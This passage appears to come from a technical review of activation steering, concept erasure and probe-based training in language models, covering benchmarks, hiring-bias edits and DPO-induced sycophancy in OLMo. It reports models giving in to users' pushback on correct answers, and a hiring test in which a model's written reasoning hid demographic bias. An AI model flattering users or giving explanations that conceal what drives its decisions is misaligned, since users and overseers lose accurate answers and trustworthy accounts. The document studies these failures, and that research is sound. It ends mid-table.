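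If the positive examples are longer or more formal than the negative ones, the difference of means also reflects length or formality, so the contrasting texts need to match in everything except the concept.

A nonlinear detector doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues used recursive feature machines to find concept vectors. This method fits a nonlinear predictor f to the activations and averages the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. It then refits the predictor, using the averaged matrix to give more weight to the directions that affect the prediction. After a few rounds, the matrix's leading eigenvector serves as the concept vector. This can find a useful direction when no linear probe fits well. But in the example above, the ideal predictor depends only on z₁ − 0.9z₂, so all its gradients, and therefore the leading eigenvector,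 point along (1, −0.9).

### LatentQA on sentiment and persona

Pan and colleagues compared how well their decoder-based method, LIT, steers sentiment against representation engineering, prompting and DExperts. DExperts adjusts next-token probabilities using two further models, one fine-tuned on positive text and the other on negative text. They started from 5,000 prompts, half of which normally led to positive text and half to negative, and tried to make the model write the opposite. A classifier scored 25 completions per prompt from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). To check for repetition, they also measured the proportion of distinct three-word sequences.

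| Method | Steering to positive (higher is better) | Steering to negative (lower is better) | Distinct sequences, positive | Distinct sequences, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.80 | 2.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DExperts | 2.43 | 3.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Representation engineering | 3.19 | 2.52 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LIT | 2.83 | 2.41 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

LIT was best at making text negative, but representation engineering was clearly better at making it positive. LIT barely beat prompting there, and a slightly smaller share of its completions counted as positive (23.0% against 24.5% for prompting). LIT's text was the most varied in both directions. The results don't include scores for the unsteered model, so they don't show how far each method moved the sentiment. They give little evidence that steering a concept as simple as sentiment requires a decoder.

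The persona comparison favours LIT more strongly, but it is only qualitative. Pan and colleagues tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 Anthropic demonstration in which a steered chatbot mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the Llama model they steered with LIT suggested the bridge's toll plaza, and its recipe was for a bridge-inspired grilled cheese sandwich. The model they steered with representation engineering made bridge puns and then produced gibberish. Pan and colleagues saw similar differences when steering towards Harry Potter and promoting veganism.

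Pan and colleagues attribute LIT's fluency to its ability to handle nonlinear concepts, but their comparison can't establish this. They trained the model's weights for LIT but used the version of representation engineering that only adds a vector. Adding a vector too strongly also often produces gibberish, so a lower strength might have given readable text. A fairer test would use LoRRA, find the best strength for each method, and have judges score persona and fluency without knowing which method produced the text.

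### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, *AxBench*, that scored every method the same way. They took lists of 500 concepts and had GPT-4o-mini write replies expressing each one. Methods that learned from examples had at most 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without. The researchers then steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B while the models answered ordinary requests.

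A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero. This penalises a common failure, in which strong steering fills the answer with the concept but leaves it incoherent or unrelated to the request. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five requests to choose the steering strength and another five to measure the result.

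Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and most methods that change activations were well behind. The main exception was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced. It learns one direction w for both reading and steering, and changes each activation z to z + sw, where s is the average of the k highest readings of w in the text. Training adjusts w to make example replies containing the concept more probable. This addresses the gap between detection and steering, because w has to change what the model writes as well as separate the examples.

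The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. The best detector in the two-dimensional example pointed in a different direction, but the noise there was known exactly. With 144 examples and thousands of coordinates, a fitted probe has little chance of learning how the noise is correlated and can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. These networks learn, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and a language model then describes what each direction seems to represent. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was partly unfair. When they used labelled data to select and describe the directions, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from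 choosing the wrong direction or describing it badly. Even so, fine-tuning ranked below prompting in the original comparison.

A developer who only wants a cheerful chatbot should probably start with a prompt. Steering makes more sense when users can get the model to ignore its instructions, or when a researcher wants to test whether an internal direction affects behaviour.

### When a direction follows the answer's letter

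A high score can also mislead about what a direction controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. The researchers gave models these labels as options A, B and C, and found directions by contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences in activations between paired prompts. A direction meant to favour "expected" might instead favour the letter C. To check, they kept the direction the same and reassigned the letters in the test questions.

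The experiments covered four models with seven to nine billion parameters, on up to 1,536 pairs of examples. With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the contrasting one by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random directions. Across the five ways of reassigning the letters, steering still favored the original target letter by 3.00 to 4.13. The advantage of the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so in some cases steering made the intended label less likely.

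Gao and colleagues then replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and changed the order of the rows. A push towards C tended to become a weaker push towards Z or 3, wherever that option appeared. They traced most of this effect to the part of the direction that strongly influences the choice between answer symbols. That part made up only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect. Removing it did not make the rest of the direction follow the meaning any better.

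The researchers usually collected activations just before the answer, after the model had read the options. Collecting them at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, cut the letter effect by 98%. A version of ITI that used lettered options had the same fault in the three models where it worked, although the original ITI experiments had LLaMA write out its answers.

Steering does not always have this fault. In the fullest NormBank test, steering Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than letters. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, OK or good, steering averaged across the models followed meaning under all five reassignments of the letters.

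Multiple-choice scores can also differ from how a model behaves when it writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy on two Llama-2 chat models, using three language models to judge 918 written answers. The refusal direction greatly raised the probability of choosing the refusing option but did not detectably increase refusals in the written answers (a change of −0.13 on the judges' scale, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48, while written answers became more sycophantic by 1.11 points. The judges' scores agreed closely with human ratings on 180 sampled answers, so judging error is unlikely to explain the difference.

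### Side effects and the choice of strength

No single steering strength suits every prompt. In the earlier sentiment example, a push of −2 was enough to flip a text with a probe score of 1.0. The same push would lower a score of 4.0 only to 2.0, which is still an 88% probability of positive sentiment. A push of −5 would flip the second text, but it would move the first much further than necessary. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniel Tan and colleagues that found steering vectors sensitive to the input and unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Contrast vectors reduce the problem because they depend on the input. Removing the component along v also adapts to the input, because it subtracts a different amount from each activation.

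Stronger steering with ITI raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness only up to a point. Beyond that, the score fell as the model answered "I have no comment" more often. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA model, ITI raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

Steering for truthfulness also made the models worse at predicting unrelated text. On ordinary web pages, Vicuna's prediction loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it gave the correct next token about half as much probability as before, on a geometric average. Steering LLaMA-7B with the difference of means, the most effective direction, raised its loss from 2.16 to 2.41, while the probes' directions raised it only to 2.21.

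Such disturbance does not necessarily make a model worse at everything. When Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA directions to other tests without further tuning, LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on real questions from Google users, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In contrast, *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to control generated text, describes ITI as limited in how well it generalises. Both of Li and colleagues' tests had the model rank given answers, so they would not show whether it had become less fluent or more likely to avoid questions.

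Some side effects of steering appear only when someone reads the text. Dathathri and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening words "The chicken" and used a classifier to steer it towards negative sentiment. The model extended "chicken" to "chickenpox" and wrote about an epidemic and a bad flu season, so the passage was negative but no longer about chicken.

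## Does training or editing with probes reduce social bias?

Social bias is a harder target than sentiment, partly because researchers measure it in several ways. Some compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Others compare the model's decisions about people, for example by giving it the same résumé under different names. Others measure readability, which is how well a probe can recover a protected attribute such as race or gender from the model's activations.

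An edit that changes a model's activations as intended may not reduce bias in its outputs. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing a gender direction from five layers of Qwen models that recommended books and films made the activations less sensitive to gender, but could push the recommendations for different genders further apart. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports a similar problem in speech recognition. Probes could easily identify the speaker's group, and steering sometimes moved later activations towards the intended group, but there was only weak evidence that steering reduced transcription errors for the affected speakers.

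### Removing the attribute from the activations

Older methods try to make the protected attribute unreadable, on the reasoning that a model can't discriminate by something it no longer represents. In adversarial training, a network learns its task while a probe, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from the network's activations. The network might classify the sentiment of tweets, for instance, while the adversary predicts their authors' race. If θ stands for the network's weights below the adversary and η for the step size, each training step is

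θ ← θ − η(∇L_task − λ∇L_adv),

where L_task and L_adv are the losses of the task and the adversary, and λ sets the adversary's influence. The minus sign before λ reverses the adversary's gradient. The adversary updates its own weights to lower L_adv, while the network below it moves in the direction that raises L_adv. Ideally, the adversary ends up guessing because the attribute has disappeared from the activations.

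But the adversary's accuracy may also fall to chance because the network changes at every step, faster than the adversary can adapt. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg used this method on tweet classifiers to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished network's activations still predicted the attribute substantially better than chance. Testing whether an attribute has been removed therefore requires a new probe.

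In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains one probe after another and subtracts each probe's direction until new probes do no better than guessing. *Amnesic Probing* uses this procedure.

The earlier two-dimensional example with correlated noise shows why one round of removal may not be enough. In that example, the concept shifted only the first coordinate, by 1, and the best probe, z₁ − 0.9z₂, was right 87% of the time. Subtracting the component along (1, −0.9) leaves only the perpendicular combination, 0.9z₁ + z₂. The concept still shifts this combination by 0.9, so a new probe would be right about 60% of the time. A second round would remove this combination too, leaving nothing. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and can undergo many rounds without being erased, but each round may discard information the model needs for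 other purposes.

In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this in a single step. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), edits the activations so that every group has the same average. Suppose that this shared average is μ, y is a person's group, and ℓ is any convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression. Then Jensen's inequality gives, for every linear probe,

E[ℓ(v·z + b, y)] ≥ E[ℓ(v·μ + b, y)].

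The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives everyone the same score. LEACE therefore guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations.

Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For two groups, the edit is

z′ = z − δ · [w·(z − m)] / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference between the two classes' averages, m is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit moves each activation along δ by an amount that depends on w, the direction of the best linear detector. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9z₂ plus a constant, which keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second. If the two classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.44.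 Replacing the first coordinate with its overall average would also make the class averages equal, but with a mean squared change of 1.25.

Decisions can still be unfair under this guarantee. Suppose a screening model computes a linear score from the edited activations and accepts everyone who scores above 2. The guarantee means that both groups have the same average score, say 0, but the spread can differ. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the model accepts about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second.

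The guarantee also covers only linear probes, and Fel and colleagues found that a quadratic probe could recover information that LEACE left behind. Even complete erasure could remove information that the task requires, because the attribute may be entangled with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which introduces a nonlinear erasure method, gives this entanglement as one reason why erasure does not guarantee fairness, and adds that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. The penalty that Fel and colleagues propose for résumé screening would instead discourage the model from relying on the attribute while leaving it in the activations.

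### Changing which sentences are likely

Pan and colleagues tested their decoder-based training method, LIT, on CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 benchmark of about 1,500 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair contains a stereotype, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics", and the other changes a few words to remove it, in this case replacing "trailer parks" with "mansions". The researchers averaged the absolute difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities over all pairs. They also counted how often the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, which should happen in 50% of pairs if the model has no preference.

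LIT's target was the decoder's description of an assistant that avoids stereotypes. For representation engineering, Pan and colleagues used LoRRA, the version that trains adapters, with instructions to pretend to be an unbiased or a biased person. Their prompting baseline put "Pretend you are unbiased." before each sentence. The other two baselines, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, used StereoSet, which contains 2,000 sequences labelled as biased or unbiased and closely resembles CrowS-Pairs.

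| Method | Llama-3-8B, log-probability gap | Llama-3-8B, stereotype preferred (%) | Gemma-3-4B, log-probability gap | Gemma-3-4B, stereotype preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3 ± 1.2 |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 8.44 ± 0.21 | 50.8 ± 1.1 |
| Representation engineering | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5 ± 1.2 | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9 ± 1.2 |
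| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5 ± 1.2 | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3 ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7 ± 1.2 | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2 ± 1.2 |
| LIT | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9 ± 1.2 | 5.07 ± 0.13 | 47.6 ± 1.2 |

Pan and colleagues don't define their ± figures, but the figures are probably standard errors, since a share of 64.3% over about 1,500 pairs would have a standard error of 1.2 points. If so, and if the runs are independent, the difference between LIT's gap on Llama and the original gap has a standard error of √(0.09² + 0.09²), or about 0.127. The fall in the gap from 4.05 to 3.70 is then about 2.75 standard errors. The fall in the share of stereotyped preferences, from 64.3% to 60.9%, is about 2.0 standard errors, which barely passes the usual 5% threshold for significance.

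On these assumptions, LIT was the only method that significantly reduced both measures on Llama, as Pan and colleagues report. But it wasn't significantly better than DPO, leading by 0.12 on the gap and 0.8 points on the share, or about 0.9 and 0.5 standard errors. DPO narrowly missed significance, improving on the original model by 1.8 and 1.5 standard errors. Because every method scored the same sentences, comparing the results pair by pair might detect smaller differences. However, these standard errors are calculated over sentences, so they leave out any variation between training runs.

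More impressively, LIT needed no labelled examples of bias to do about as well as DPO. The effect was still modest. A gap of 4.05 means that, on a geometric average, one sentence in a pair was about 57 times as probable as the other, and LIT reduced this ratio to about 40.

On Gemma, LIT lowered the share of stereotyped preferences from 57.3% to 47.6%, so the model now slightly favoured the sentences without stereotypes. This was closer to the neutral 50% than before, but prompting and DPO ended closer still. Prompting looks much worse on the other measure, because it widened the gap from 5.59 to 8.44. The two measures can disagree because a model that strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and the alternative in the other half gets a perfect 50% with a very large gap.

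Representation engineering also lowered the share on Llama but widened the gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that it pushed some pairs past equality because bias may not correspond to a single linear direction. However, supervised fine-tuning widened the gap even more and barely changed the share, so a wider gap need not come from overshooting or from a linear method.

CrowS-Pairs may not be a good measure of bias. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined it and three similar benchmarks, including StereoSet. They found that it was often unclear what the benchmarks counted as a stereotype, and that many pairs had faults. Some contained no meaningful stereotype, and others changed more than the group or had errors in grammar or spelling. The trailer-park pair has another problem, which is that "trailer parks" and "mansions" are not equally common. Even a model that had learned no link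 between housing and alcoholism would probably give the two sentences different probabilities. An unbiased model would therefore probably not have a gap of zero, and 50% is only a rough guide to neutrality.

### Editing activations in hiring decisions

Hiring experiments are easier to interpret, because a model that accepts a résumé under one name and rejects it under another has treated the two applicants differently. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran such experiments with résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or White, male or female applicants, and always told the models not to discriminate.

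With a simple prompt, the instruction kept interview rates nearly equal across groups. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever bias emerged, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

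Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, and it gave other reasons each time, so a developer who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

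To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited activations while the model ran, without changing its weights. They first computed the difference of means between the groups on a separate set of synthetic decision prompts. They then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to a unit vector u. The edit changes an activation z to

z′ = z − (z·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average values along u. If the averages were 5 for men and 7 for women, for example, every activation would get a value of 6. The software makes this edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

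In early tests, the researchers instead set the values along u to zero. This severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because zero can be far from any value the model normally produces, while the midpoint is always between the groups. Unlike LEACE, the midpoint edit does not guarantee that linear probes will fail to detect race or gender. Dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the actual difference of means, so the groups' averages can still differ in other directions. Karvonen and Marks aimed to equalise decisions, not to remove every trace of race and gender from the model.

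The edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from synthetic prompts that indicated race through names or explicit descriptions. That test compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks discuss an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, which erased race from smaller models but reduced bias by only about half and generalised poorly to new prompts.

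The table shows the side effects for the four open-weight models, in per cent. The second and third columns give accuracy on the MMLU exam, and the last two give the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
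| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The loss of general ability was negligible for two models and largest for Gemma-3 12B, at 3.7 points. That model's acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain the whole increase. Raising one group's acceptance rate to match the other's would raise the average by only half the gap, or about 6 points for a gap of 12. The edit must have made the model more lenient overall. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

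These results are stronger evidence of reduced bias than LIT's CrowS-Pairs scores, because they concern hiring decisions and the effect is large. But the experiments left out much of real hiring, since they covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts usually had no detailed job description. The edit also requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not test it on the commercial models.

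### Newer studies of the bias

Studies from 2026 support the finding that hiring bias persists, but they test the models without the edit. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumé data. They had a language model suggest concepts that might affect decisions and then rewrite the résumés to add or remove each one. Their method reports a bias only if the tested model's reasoning seldom mentions it. The racial and gender biases again favoured Black and female applicants, but the gaps were smaller, about 3 to 5 points.

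The direction of the bias may depend on the age of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points. The later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. The prompts contained job postings but no descriptions of company culture, so the gaps might be larger in the settings that Karvonen and Marks found most difficult. An advantage of setting activations to a midpoint is that a developer doesn't need to know beforehand which group the model favours.

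The developer has to know which attributes to edit. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The study also compared ten of these models with their versions from before fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning had enlarged all three effects. Editing only race and gender might leave the disadvantage for disabled candidates unchanged.

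Bias could also affect a decision through a non-demographic concept such as expertise. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) describes an expertise direction, the difference of means between résumés that fitted a job and résumés that didn't. Steering along it noticeably changed hiring rates in every model tested. If a name lowers the model's estimate of an applicant's expertise in early layers, removing race only from later layers would leave that estimate in place. This may be one reason to edit every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did.

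### Fair decisions with race still readable

A model can also make equal decisions while its activations still differ by race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White people. The model approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence, but the difference between the groups' average activations grew through the network, reaching a length of about 1,200 near the end.

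Tripathy and Buckmann then added this difference to the activations in the middle layers, which reversed almost all of the affected decisions at some settings. Shifting the activations toward one race could change decisions that the opposite shift barely affected, and the direction that worked in Gemma was the opposite of the one that worked in another model, Qwen2.5. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine activations as well as decisions.

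However, the pushes in this experiment were 5 to 40 times as large as the average difference between the two groups. The experiment shows that a large enough change along this direction can alter a decision, but not that the ordinary difference between two names does. The equal approval rates suggest that this ordinary difference had little effect on these applications. Karvonen and Marks's experiments give a more practical reason for concern, because models that treated applicants equally under a simple prompt began to favour one group when the prompt described a real company.

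## Can a model be trained not to rely on a concept it still represents?

Karvonen and Marks made hiring decisions fairer by overwriting part of a model's activations every time it ran. Fel and colleagues instead train a model to ignore a concept while leaving it in the activations. Some concepts need to stay in the activations. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so erasing the concept of harmfulness could make the model more dangerous. A chatbot also has to recognise that a user disagrees with it to reply sensibly, but the disagreement alone shouldn't change its answer to a factual question.

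A model's decision to refuse a request should depend on the request's harmfulness, so relying on a concept isn't always a fault. The developer has to specify both the concept and the output that should not depend on it.

### Penalising the use of a concept

The method splits a model at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point compute an activation z, and the layers after it turn z into a number s(z), the readout. This could be a classifier's score for one class, or the margin by which a language model prefers one answer to another. If v is the concept's direction, with length 1, the training loss is

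L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · E[ν(z, v)²].

R is the ordinary task loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E is the average over training examples. The attribution ν measures how much the concept affects the readout. Its two main forms are:

- gradient: ν = ∇s(z)·v
- gradient times input: ν = (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

The gradient form measures how fast the readout changes as the activation moves along v. Gradient times input multiplies this by the activation's component along v, so examples with little of the concept contribute little. Training with either form requires one backward pass from the readout to compute ∇s(z) and a second to compute how the weights affect that gradient.

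For a linear readout, s(z) = w·z + b, the gradient is w everywhere. The gradient penalty is therefore (w·v)², and the gradient-times-input penalty is (w·v)² multiplied by the average of (z·v)². As long as the activations vary along v, both are zero exactly when w·v = 0, which means the readout is orthogonal to the concept.

For example, suppose a classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds using two coordinates. The first, z₁, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second, z₂, is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land. If the target is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the readout w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is exactly right on these photographs whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both satisfy this, but for a waterbird over land the first pair gives 0 and the second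 gives 1.

The background's direction is v = (0, 1), so both forms of the penalty equal λw₂². The penalty is 0.25λ for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and zero for (1, 0). Any positive λ therefore makes (1, 0) the only solution that minimizes the total loss, even though the training photographs contain no waterbird over land.

In a deep network, training can also lower the gradient-times-input penalty by shrinking z·v, which removes the concept from that direction instead of making the later layers ignore it. A developer can prevent this by stopping gradients from flowing through the factor z·v.

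### Ablation and preventative steering

Two methods from 2025 also try to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model to rely on an unwanted concept. Concept ablation fine-tuning, proposed by Helena Casademunt and colleagues, subtracts each activation's component along the unwanted direction during training. In the bird example, this sets z₂ to zero, so training finds w₁ = 1 but never changes w₂. If w₂ started at zero, the finished classifier ignores the background, but if it started at 0.5, the classifier uses the background again once the developer turns off the ablation. Ablation can therefore keep a model from learning to rely on a concept, but it doesn't necessarily remove existing reliance. The penalty does both in this example.

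Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can produce one automatically from a written description of a trait, by taking a difference of means and choosing the layer where steering has the strongest effect. To reduce an unwanted trait, a developer can subtract its vector while the model runs, or add it during fine-tuning, which is known as preventative steering. If the training data favour flattery, the added vector already supplies it, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning.

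In the bird example, adding τv to every activation changes the readout by τw₂. If the readout has a trainable constant b, training can cancel this change by lowering b by τw₂, so preventative steering has no effect on the weights. If there is no such constant and the two kinds of bird are equally common, steering adds ½τ²w₂² to a loss of half the squared error, which is the gradient penalty with λ = τ²/2. Fel and colleagues derive both results for linear readouts in general. Language models are not linear, so developers have to test how well preventative steering works on them.

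### Tests with images

Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on a version of Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In all 2,066 of their training images, the bird appeared on its usual background. To find the background's direction, they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and took the difference of means, without labels for the kind of bird. They recalculated the direction every 100 training steps in case it changed.

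They then trained DINOv2, an image model, and measured its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%, about the same as guessing. The different penalties, applied at the last layer, reached 93% to 97.7%. When they froze DINOv2 and trained only a readout on top of it, erasing the background gave about the same accuracy as penalising its use, but only the penalties left the background readable to the original probe. When they trained the whole model and applied each method at a middle layer, the penalties gave higher accuracy than erasure.

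The choice of direction mattered more than the form of the penalty when the image model was frozen. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means, about 80% with a logistic probe's direction, and 61% to 63% with a least-squares detector. The earlier example with correlated noise helps explain this. In that example, a combination of coordinates orthogonal to the best detector still changed with the concept, so a penalty along the detector's direction would not penalize a readout that used that combination.

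The penalty can also apply only in certain circumstances. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when there was one, and otherwise by the ball. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the classifier's score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%.

A more realistic test used chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Either penalising or erasing the drain direction closed most of this gap.

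In another version, a language model looked at the image features that best separated the two classes and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the disease. It had no labels showing which patients had drains. Penalising eight directions based on its choices matched or exceeded balanced training in several cases. But the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a worst-group accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That accuracy is also far too low for medical use. The experiment shows that a developer may not need to identify a shortcut by hand, but not that the penalty is better than balanced data.

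### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking data

In the image experiments, the researchers knew which examples were misleading. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case where nobody could find such examples. They studied OLMo 3, a family of language models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. In their test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU and the user then objects with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, measured on 1,000 questions that every model in the study first answered correctly.

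OLMo-3-7B gave in more often after DPO (32% of the time) than after supervised fine-tuning (12%). In about half of the DPO pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo's developers made the pairs this way because a model can improve by learning how a strong model's answers differ from a weak one's. But Qwen3-32B also gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

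When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same text, so the increase must depend on which model's answers the training favours. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why. Training with DPO is equivalent to learning a reward for each answer y, and the reward that best explains these labels is

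r(y) = ln[p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the strong and weak models give to y. This reward is high for anything the strong model is much more likely to write, including a retraction after an objection. Using the two models' sycophancy rates gives a log ratio of ln 22.5, or about 3.1, which becomes −3.1 when the labels are swapped. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, this log ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy. However, the formula does not explain how a model learns about retractions from answers that contain none. The larger teachers also differed from the smaller ones in many other ways, so the correlation may not be due only to sycophancy.

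Blank and colleagues searched the data for direct examples and found almost none. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and the assistant never wrongly gave in. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

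They also tried filtering with a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour. For each pair of answers, it compares the difference between their activations with the overall change that DPO made to the model, then removes the pairs that match best. Removing 60,000 pairs barely reduced sycophancy. In a separate test, training on a random 75,000 pairs produced the full increase in sycophancy, so there seems to be no small set of bad examples to remove.

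### Training OLMo with the penalty

Fel and colleagues repeated the OLMo experiment and also found that less than 1% of the data looked sycophantic. To find a direction for sycophancy, they wrote pairs of replies to the same objection, one giving in ("You're right, I apologize for the mistake") and one standing firm, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of reply in the model from before DPO. Steering along this direction could lower the share of changed answers to 0% or raise it to 90%, while a random direction could lower it only to 43%.

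Here the readout is the margin between the better and worse answers, which DPO tries to raise, and the penalty is meant to make this margin depend less on the sycophancy direction. Fel and colleagues applied the penalty after layer 17 of 32, with λ = 0.3, in the run they document most fully. They trained on 124,942 pairs for 975 steps and recalculated the direction every ten steps.

The table compares the results for the 7B model. The goal was to keep sycophancy at its level before DPO without losing DPO's gains on six benchmarks of general ability.

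| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes the pairs that most activate a sycophancy probe | Small reduction in sycophancy after removing 30,000 pairs |
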